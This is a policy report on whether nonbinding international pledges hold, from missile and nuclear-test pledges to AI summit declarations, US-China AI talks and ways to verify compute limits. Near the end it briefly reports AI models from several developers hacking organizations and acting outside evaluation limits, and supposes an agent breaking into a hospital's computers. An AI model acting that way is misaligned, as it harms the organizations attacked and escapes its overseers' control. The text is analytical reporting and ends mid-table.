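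The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. Chinese hackers could steal the plans of a fighter aircraft to learn about American defenses without breaking the pledge, but they would break it if they passed the plans to a Chinese manufacturer to help it win sales. An investigator who finds the intrusion may be unable to tell who received the files or whether the government ordered the theft.

Private security companies supplied much of the public evidence. FireEye examined 182 intrusions into American networks since early 2013 by 72 groups it suspected of being based in China or working for the Chinese government. By its count, intrusions fell from 60 in February 2013 to a handful by June 2016. Lawfare treats this as a sign that companies can help verify such agreements. But a skeptic told the Christian Science Monitor that the sample was too small to establish a trend.

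Even if the fall was real, the pledge can explain only part of it. Intrusions had been falling steadily before September 2015, then dropped more sharply. According to SC Media's *China cyber incursions drop, but more focused, report*, FireEye pointed to changes in China's political and military institutions. Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and trying to stop officials from using state hackers for private profit. FireEye also credited public exposure of the hackers and US government action, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers in 2014.

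The hackers may also have become harder to catch. CFR's *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites a US assistant attorney general who confirmed that the attacks were fewer but more focused. Some groups may have turned to other countries. The security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defense, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. In June 2016 an American official told reporters that the government was not yet ready to say China was fully complying, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage* (2016). FireEye had found new "back doors" for later access at two or more American firms, but no evidence that the hackers had taken data.

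By late 2018 the American government had concluded that China was breaking the pledge. In December it charged two Chinese hackers over a campaign that had reached many companies through the firms that managed their computer systems. Prosecutors said the campaign began in about 2014, before the pledge, so some of the theft may never have stopped. China denied the charges. By then the United States had imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over technology theft, so China had less to gain from complying.

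The pledge influenced other promises. China made a similar agreement with Britain a month later, and the G20 countries accepted the same principle in November 2015. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, sees the summit as the foundation for an international norm. But governments can endorse a norm without changing what their intelligence services do, and most of the evidence of restraint comes from the pledge's first year.

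### Human control of nuclear weapons

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* identifies the statement as the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise resembled the previous year's.

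The two leaders did not define human control. A government could satisfy the statement by giving an officer an hour to question a computer's recommendation or only thirty seconds to approve it, even though thirty seconds may leave the officer very little control over the decision. A government could also change its command software without other countries noticing, because that software is among the most closely guarded military secrets.

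If one country discovered a breach, it would gain nothing by automating its own launch decisions in response. It could complain in public or cut off talks, but the leaders did not agree on a procedure for raising suspicions. Russia, which has more nuclear weapons than China, was not part of the statement.

Nobody has reported a breach in the two years since the statement. This is weak evidence that the two governments have complied, because a breach would be so hard to detect. It is no evidence that the statement changed what they did, because neither had announced a plan to give up human control. The statement may be most valuable as a starting point, which is how NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) described it. The two governments made further statements about AI in 2026.

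### How researchers score G7 and G20 promises

The University of Toronto has a much larger record of nonbinding promises. Its researchers and students have scored G7 promises since 1996 and began scoring G20 promises the same way after that group's first leaders' summit in 2008. They count the promises leaders make at a summit, select a sample and look for public evidence of what each member did over roughly the next year.

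A member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 if it fails to comply or acts against the promise. The researchers average these scores and convert the result into a percentage:

percentage = 50 × (average score + 1)

If three of the G7's eight members (counting the European Union) comply, four make some progress and one does nothing, the average score is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25, which converts to 62.5 percent. A government that starts work on every promise and finishes none scores 50 percent.

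Average compliance with G7 summit pledges was 80 percent for the latest summit assessed, held in 2025 at Kananaskis, Canada, down from 92 percent for 2024 and 96 percent for 2023 (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*). The average across all G7 summits is 78 percent, according to *G7 France*. G20 compliance is slightly lower. It averaged 70 percent for the 2024 summit (Wu and Kaur, 2025, *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*), close to the overall 71 percent that Kirton (2026), in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance*, calculated from 447 assessments.

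These averages are less impressive given how vague some of the promises were. At Kananaskis, the leaders said they were determined to improve border management and would "continue to work with" developing countries on infrastructure. Every member scored 100 percent on both. The leaders also promised to write a roadmap for critical minerals markets, with minimum criteria and a way to trace the minerals. This was one of the few promises to produce something specific, and members averaged 31 percent on it, with none receiving full marks.

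Without the four promises that got perfect scores, the Kananaskis average would still be about 76 percent, but many of the other promises were almost as easy to keep. Members averaged 88 percent on a promise to adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems, something most governments would have done without a summit. The G20 Research Group has made a similar complaint about the 2025 Johannesburg summit, where most of the 195 commitments were to continue existing work.

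The choice of promises may inflate the scores further. Wu and Kaur chose 13 of the 174 promises made in Rio to assess, partly by whether members could comply to some degree within a year. That criterion makes scoring practical but tends to exclude promises that require long or painful reforms. Because the period is short, a promise can also lapse in its third year without affecting its score.

The scores are still useful for comparing governments on the same promises. The United States averaged 27 percent on the Rio commitments, the lowest of any member, and failed outright on eight of the thirteen. The Biden administration made those commitments in November 2024, but the Trump administration was in office for most of the scoring period. The United States scored 73 percent on the Kananaskis promises, which the Trump administration joined in making. The two sets of promises differ, so the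 change of president may not explain the whole gap, but a government's promises seem less likely to be kept when its successor disagrees with them.

### Comparing the five promises

| | Visibility of a breach | Ability to respond in kind | Parties | Outsiders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile exports, 1987 | High for missile tests, low for sales of parts | Poor, since another sale spreads the technology | 7, now 35 | North Korea, Iran and China weaken it | Still in force, but the United States has loosened its drone rules |
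| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | High in the atmosphere, low for small underground tests | Good, but slow | 3 | France kept testing | Ended after almost three years |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991–92 | Low, with no inspections | Possible, but of little military use | 2 | Little effect | Large cuts, though Russia's are uncertain |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Partial, since the purpose is hard to prove | Poor, so the United States relied on sanctions | 2 | Little effect | Early fall in intrusions, then American accusations of a breach |
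| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Very low | Possible, but dangerous | 2 | Russia and other nuclear states | No known breach, but too early and too hidden to judge |

Visibility does not explain which pledges held. The Soviet Union ended the test moratorium in full view, while the United States and Russia made deep cuts in tactical weapons that neither could inspect. The ability to respond in kind does not explain it either, since that was greatest for the moratorium, which failed. Pledges also did not need a small membership to last, because the missile regime has the most members and has lasted longest.

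The most convincing explanation for the difference is how much governments still wanted what they had promised to give up. Tactical weapons had lost much of their purpose by 1991, and most members of the missile regime had little interest in selling large missiles. Weapons designers, however, still wanted nuclear tests, and stolen technology was still valuable to Chinese companies. The American decision on drones fits this pattern. Routine also seems to have helped the missile regime, because its members meet regularly and write its control list into national law, which the governments in the test moratorium never did.

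This explanation relies partly on hindsight. After a government breaks a promise, it is easy to conclude that it wanted the forbidden thing more than it wanted to keep the promise. Estimates of each government's interests made before anyone knew the outcome would be better evidence.

Even with such estimates, five cases could not settle the matter. If we treated visibility, response, membership, outsiders and self-interest as yes-or-no factors, they could combine in 32 ways, and five cases can cover at most five of them. The outcomes are also open to dispute. The hacking pledge was probably a success if we count only whether governments kept their promises in the first year, but if we require full and verified compliance, we could not be confident that any of the five succeeded.

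## What governments have promised on frontier AI and what they did next

Governments have made much milder promises about frontier AI than about missiles or nuclear tests. At the AI summits, no government promised to stop building any kind of model or to keep one off the market. They mostly promised to meet again, study the risks and share what they learned. Keeping such promises is weak evidence that a government would keep a more demanding one. A few of the promises can be checked because they set a date or named a specific output.

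| Summit text | Endorsed by | US and Britain | China | Key wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | "resolve to support" a network of safety research |
| Seoul declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | "strive to promote" cooperation on safety research |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | "plan to collaborate" on thresholds for severe risk |
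| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | Yes | "identified priorities and launched concrete actions" |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN farm fund | Yes | Yes | "take note of" voluntary schemes |

### Bletchley's promise to keep studying

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the governments at Bletchley Park warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

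The governments kept both promises, at least at first. They met in Seoul six months later, and Britain commissioned a report on the state of the science from a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The group published an interim version in May 2024, the full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. Time reported that the United States commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to back it.

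Other parts of the Bletchley declaration are much harder to break. The governments said they would focus on "building respective risk-based policies", but added that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an executive order that required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. This did not break the declaration, because it did not require any particular policy.

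### The missed deadline on severe risks

The most demanding promise came in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ministers planned to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. Their examples included a model that could help a terrorist group make chemical weapons and one that could evade human oversight. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" in time for the Paris summit the following February. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the statement.

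The British government made the promise sound firmer when it announced in a press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, that nations had "signed up to developing proposals" over the coming months. The OECD held a public consultation on risk thresholds that summer, but the governments published no joint proposal before the Paris summit, and the Paris statement does not mention thresholds. The governments had stated only an ambition, so it is debatable whether they broke their word, but they did not produce what the press release had led people to expect.

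The task was also difficult, much more so than defining a minimum interest rate. Suppose governments agree that a model is too dangerous if it gives a beginner meaningful help with a chemical weapon. They still have to decide how much a beginner knows, how much help is meaningful, and whether to compare the model with a search engine or a textbook. One institute might test chemistry students and another people with no training, and they could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

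### The companies' separate promises

Sixteen AI companies made their own promises at Seoul, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The leaders only "note" these commitments in the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), and governments did not guarantee them.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would explain how the company would test for severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if a model approached that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

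By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published such a framework, according to a count by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, were among the eight that had not. Some of the twelve were late. xAI, for instance, published a draft in February 2025 and said it would finish the framework within three months. It released its Grok 4 model in July and the final framework in August. Publication is only the first part of the promise, and it is much harder to establish whether the companies have followed their frameworks, because they make most of the relevant decisions internally.

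### The network of safety institutes

At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU also agreed to cooperate through their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models and study their risks. They annexed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) to the declaration, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that they would launch an international network. They launched it in San Francisco that November, with the United States as the first chair.

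The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had endorsed the statement of intent but did not join as separate members, while Kenya joined without having endorsed it. China had agreed at Bletchley to support a research network but was not a member of this one.

The network soon began testing models together. In a pilot exercise in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran similar tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 to see how much small differences in method changed the results. In 2025 members tested two models' safeguards in ten languages, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language. A third exercise, published that July, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It examined whether they would leak private information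 or help with fraud, and how well they could conduct cyberattacks.

The network's joint tests are good evidence that members did the scientific work they had promised. Such tests can help institutes agree on what a result means, which any common threshold would require. But the tests mainly used models that anyone could already download, and the network could not delay a release. The American and British institutes did test some models together before release, including OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, with access the companies gave voluntarily.

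Within about a year of the launch, the two leading institutes and the network had all dropped "safety" from their names.

| Original name | New name | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | February 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2025 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 |

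The British institute's new name reflected a greater emphasis on crime and national security. Its work on weapons and cyberattacks continued, but the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American center's purpose changed more. The Commerce Department told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and to assess the capabilities of foreign AI systems. In September 2025 the center published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones.

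Britain became the network's coordinator when the network changed its name. The United States remained a member, so the network has survived a change of American president, unlike the Iran nuclear deal. It may have survived partly because members could easily change its purpose, and because comparing test methods is useful even to a government that mainly wants to beat its competitors.

### Paris and New Delhi

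The Paris AI Action Summit turned from severe risks to access, jobs and energy. In the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), participants said they had "launched concrete actions to advance the public interest". A second copy of the statement includes a note limiting it to civil uses of AI, as at previous summits. The EU's member governments treated the statement as nonbinding. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records their unanimous vote under the heading "Approval of an NBI", apparently short for nonbinding instrument.

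Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries signed, while Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gave 61. The total may have risen as more governments joined.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement did not offer enough practical clarity on global governance or deal adequately with national security. A text with more about security might have persuaded Britain, but a more demanding one would probably have made the United States even less likely to sign.

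One action in the Paris statement is easy to check. Participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and the agency launched it in April 2025. This promise was kept, but it had little to do with the dangers governments had described at Bletchley.

The United States and Britain were back among the signatories at New Delhi, along with China and Russia. The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration mostly consists of governments "taking note" of voluntary platforms and guidelines. Its section on security recognizes the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The words "safety", "frontier" and "catastrophic" do not appear in the text. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the change of subject more favorably, as India widening the discussion to AI's effects on development.

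The closest thing to a testable commitment is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of safety tools, benchmarks and good practices. The governments recognized its development but did not set a deadline or say who would maintain it or what it had to contain, so no government would break a promise if the collection stayed nearly empty. The declaration is still gaining support. India's embassy in Belgrade lists 89 endorsers on its website, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) lists 91.

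The first and last of the five summit texts are the only ones that both the United States and China endorsed. A longer list of endorsers did not mean more commitment on frontier risks. Governments may have weakened the text partly to bring everyone in, but they did not need to at Bletchley, where both countries accepted a warning about catastrophic harm. The host's priorities also changed from one summit to the next, and the American government changed between Seoul and Paris.

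### The G7 code and its reports

The G7 instead wrote instructions for companies. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, G7 leaders published a code of conduct with eleven actions for organizations that develop advanced AI. The actions include testing for risks before release, reporting serious incidents and protecting models from theft. The code came out of talks called the Hiroshima Process, after the site of that year's G7 summit. The leaders "call on" companies to apply the code, but companies are not committed to it unless they agree.

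The G7 governments made one promise of their own, to work with the OECD and others on ways to monitor whether companies followed the code, and they kept it. The OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025 and published the first reports that April. Companies answer questions such as how they identify risks, test their models and handle incidents, and anyone can read the answers online.

Twenty organizations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but Meta and xAI did not. Many of the other participants were not building frontier models, so the reports cover less of frontier development than you would expect from their number.

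The framework makes it easier to compare companies' descriptions of their own practices, but the OECD doesn't check whether those descriptions are accurate. A company could describe a careful testing process and then skip it before a rushed release. The reports resemble the self-assessment that a country sends FATF at the start of an evaluation, without the visit and ratings that follow. Governments delivered what they had promised, but they still cannot tell from the reports whether a company follows the code.

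### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

The United States and China have dealt with the most serious risks mainly in bilateral talks. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's first discussion of AI guardrails in 2026, in Beijing in May, ended with nothing signed, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out American chip export controls, the subject on which the two governments were least likely to agree.

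Trump had little enthusiasm for broader limits. He was publicly rejecting guardrails when the United States and China held their first AI dialogue (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to China's summary, Xi told Trump that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

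The visit produced two written promises. In separate but nearly identical lists, the United States and China said they had set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and had agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China promised it "in November 2026". The White House also called AI "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred name for it.

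Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) places the AI promises seventh on China's list. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that there was no formal AI agreement and called on Washington and Beijing to talk regularly.

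On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These aims are more specific than anything in the September lists, but they were one official's expectations and not a joint text.

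A week later, neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without those details, it was impossible to judge whether the channel worked.

Those details would matter in an emergency. Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent during a test, and the agent breaks into computers at a Chinese hospital. The company would first have to notice and tell the US government. Officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report, knowing that a warning might embarrass the company and reveal something about its technology. Someone in China would have to receive the message and have the authority to act on it. The treaty on nuclear accidents leaves a similar judgment to the country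 responsible, but the two governments have not yet publicly defined the AI channel even to that extent.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

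The next day Bessent announced something more specific. He said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

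Even Bessent's own words leave the promise's scope unclear. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. If a warship let an AI system fire at incoming missiles because the crew would react too slowly, that would break the first version but probably not the second. Neither version defines how much a human must be involved.

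The promise that Joe Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024 had the same gap and covered only nuclear weapons, but it was better documented. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported at the time that an official Chinese summary echoed the White House's written statement. The Shenzhen understanding has no shared text, so if an American official accused China of breaking it, China could reply that it had never agreed to those terms.

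In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the military understanding. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing.

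### A voluntary scheme hardens in Washington

The US government has also tried voluntary arrangements with American AI companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American safety institute access to important new models before and after their release. An executive order in June 2026 went further, calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated explicitly that it imposed no licensing requirement.

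The government soon showed it had other ways to stop a release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

That description is persuasive even though the framework remains voluntary on paper. A company that has watched the government take a competitor's models off the market has a strong reason to cooperate, whatever the order says about licenses. But the Arrangement hardened very differently. EU law gives export credit agencies published rules and a court to interpret them. The American framework depends on officials' discretion, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information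 about it. So outsiders cannot tell what a company must do to get a model approved, or whether officials treat competitors alike.

The summits also appear to have contributed little to the change. At Seoul, ministers had recognized their role in promoting outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks, and early access would help with these. But the American government relied on powers it already had and could change its demands without consulting any other government.

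### Where binding law exists

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI, a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. It still did not have enough at the end of 2025.

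Ratifying the convention would not create an international regime for frontier models. It requires governments to protect rights when public bodies use AI, but leaves them considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies. Governments do not have to apply it to national security, and it sets no threshold at which a developer must stop training a model or delay its release.

Domestic and EU laws go further than the international pledges. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The Act gave the European Commission the power to fine developers from August 2026. Since 2023, China has required many providers of public generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and register their models, although its rules cover political content as much as catastrophic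 risk.

California adopted a law in 2025 that resembles part of what the companies had promised at Seoul. Since the law took effect in January 2026, large developers of frontier models have had to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. A signatory that missed the Seoul deadline risked only criticism, but a large developer that fails to publish its framework under the California law can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

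## Could notice, matching and peer review work for frontier AI?

Governments could copy the Arrangement's procedures for frontier AI without negotiating a treaty. Each would warn the others before one of its developers skipped an agreed safety test, giving them time to respond. Regular reviews would show which governments had kept their word. But people who study AI agreements disagree about whether such a nonbinding arrangement is worth building.

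### Soft pledges first, a treaty, or neither

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, would start with nonbinding agreements and declarations of principles. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), they expect short-term progress to come from such commitments, which could lead to firmer agreements. They think a treaty would take too long to negotiate and ratify, and that the American, Chinese and European approaches are too far apart for one.

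Talks can also be useful before anyone promises anything. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said talks on AI safety give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Dylan Welch argues in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) that the two governments should build channels now because they will need them when the risks become harder to ignore.

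Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty that would cover every model trained with more computation than a threshold set by national AI safety institutes. The institutes would examine each model's inner workings during development, and governments would have to pause the work if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. The treaty is conditional because a model that passes can go ahead. Both the United States and China would have to join.

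Aaron Scher and colleagues go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposing a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban some research, while leaving today's AI applications available. Because the two governments do not trust each other, checks on compliance are central to the plan.

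The best argument for a treaty is that a government will not hold back its own developers for long if it suspects that its rival is racing ahead. But making an agreement legally binding does not remove that suspicion. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention is binding but has no inspections, and that the Soviet Union, despite being a party to it, secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the program. Inspections can also stop, as they did under the New START nuclear treaty when Russia halted them in 2022, the year before it suspended its participation.

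Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that we should expect little from either approach. The United States can regulate its own companies if it wants to, so it gains nothing by letting other countries constrain them. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. The paper concludes that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis, when doing nothing is worse than cooperating.

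Chatham House wrote in March 2026 that competition had brought discussions to a standstill. The two governments have since opened a dialogue and agreed to create an incident channel. But neither has accepted a limit on what its developers may build, so the main argument still holds.

If progress does depend on a crisis, nonbinding agreements may be more useful. The IAEA's voluntary guidelines did not stop the Soviet government from keeping quiet about Chernobyl, but they made the treaty that followed quicker to draft. Governments that had already agreed on how to test AI models and report incidents could move faster after an AI disaster, but only if they had prepared for that kind of disaster.

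### Can other governments see a breach?

A cheap export loan is hard to keep secret because the buyer will mention it to other bidders, hoping for a better offer. Nobody has a similar reason to tell Chinese officials that an American developer skipped a safety test. Customers usually don't know, and the developer has a strong incentive not to tell anyone.

A large training run is easier to detect because it needs a large building and a lot of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures data centers by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. A center with 10,000 of these chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One program for searching satellite images found every data center in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment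 for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

Whether satellites can catch a violation therefore depends on how strict the limit is. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, while two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵. The times below assume each chip completes 400 trillion useful operations a second.

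| Operations | With 1,000 chips | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A government could break the strictest limit on computation in a month with a data center that satellites would probably miss. Breaking the loosest limit within a year would take a data center that is hard to hide. But a loose limit permits more dangerous models, and governments would have to lower it as developers learn to do more with less computation. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that better algorithms and methods for spreading training across many sites could make checking much harder.

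Governments would have other sources of information besides satellites. Under most of these proposals, countries would declare their chips when they joined, so inspectors would need to find only the hidden ones. Public sources already link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten still cannot rule out a deliberately hidden center with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their figure for what satellites can detect rests on one study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

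A satellite can't detect a skipped test, so other governments would need information from inside the company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to get it. Three use technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Governments could start using the human sources fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state that punishes informants. The technical methods will probably be possible to evade until researchers make substantial progress.

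*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 technical mechanisms and similarly finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. A reliable meter built into AI chips, for example, would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. For now, regulators depend on developers' own reports of how much computing they use.

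*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips in a way both sides could trust. The device would help inspectors check whether a company had declared all its work, but not whether that work was allowed.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that governments could test some methods on chip exports before relying on them in an AI agreement. One method times how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers of the server. The exporting country would learn that a chip had gone missing, but it would still have to decide how to respond.

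Even complete access to a model would not be enough to establish whether it is safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors had equipment for distinguishing types of missile by their neutron signatures. AI researchers have no comparable instrument, and they do not agree on how to interpret what they find inside a model.

Other governments could therefore see whether a country requires safety tests and whether its developers say they have run them, but it would be much harder to learn whether the developers ran them honestly. An AI agreement would mostly lack the early warning that lets export credit agencies match each other in time.

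### Who controls the models, and who would take part

Export credit agencies wrote the rules for their own loans, but the officials who negotiate about AI do not build frontier models. Companies build them and have far more money than their regulators. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend $527 billion on capital investments in 2026. The EU allotted about €1 billion to carry out and enforce its AI Act.

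Governments can take control when they want to, as the United States did in June when it made Anthropic withdraw two models, but learning what companies are doing is harder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, and compares these evaluators to the supervisors that some bank regulators place inside banks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and that a White House accord recommends comparable steps for the whole industry. Evaluators working inside a company would be well placed to notice a skipped test. But Amodei runs one of the leading developers, and a company that invites its own evaluators can also remove them.

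Domestic law would make that access more dependable. If a national law required developers to tell their own government before skipping a test, the government could keep an international promise to give notice by passing that information on. California and the EU already require some reporting. The United States has no comparable federal law, though Amodei has called for one that would include embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could already require cloud companies to identify their large customers and report how much computing those customers use. A new administration could repeal such rules, as the American exemption for company owners shows.

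Membership is a smaller problem for frontier AI than for export credit, at least at first, because the United States and China are far ahead of other countries and an agreement between them would cover most of the activity that matters. But they are also each other's main competitors, so a single defection could end the agreement, whereas in Bunte and colleagues' model defection spreads from member to member.

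It is also unclear whether both governments think they would be better off showing restraint than racing. In the 1970s, finance ministries could calculate what subsidies cost them, but nobody can reliably estimate the danger from an AI model. President Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a government that believes this will accept considerable risk to win.

Several incidents this summer may have made restraint look more attractive. In July, OpenAI's models hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organizations that month. Welch adds that Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of safety evaluations. American and Chinese developers therefore have a similar problem. But the damage so far has been small, which Amodei concedes makes the OpenAI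 incident easy to dismiss.

### When matching adds to the danger

When one government matches another's loan subsidy, both treasuries spend money and the buyer gets a cheaper loan. If an AI developer matches a competitor's cut in safety testing, the two are back on equal terms, as they are with subsidies, but everyone is then exposed to two less thoroughly tested models instead of one.

In this invented example, countries A and B each have one developer about to release a model. If only A's developer skips its tests, it reaches customers first, so A gains 4 points and B loses 4. A, B and the rest of the world also each lose 1 point for every untested model, because of the danger it creates.

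| | Country A | Country B | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
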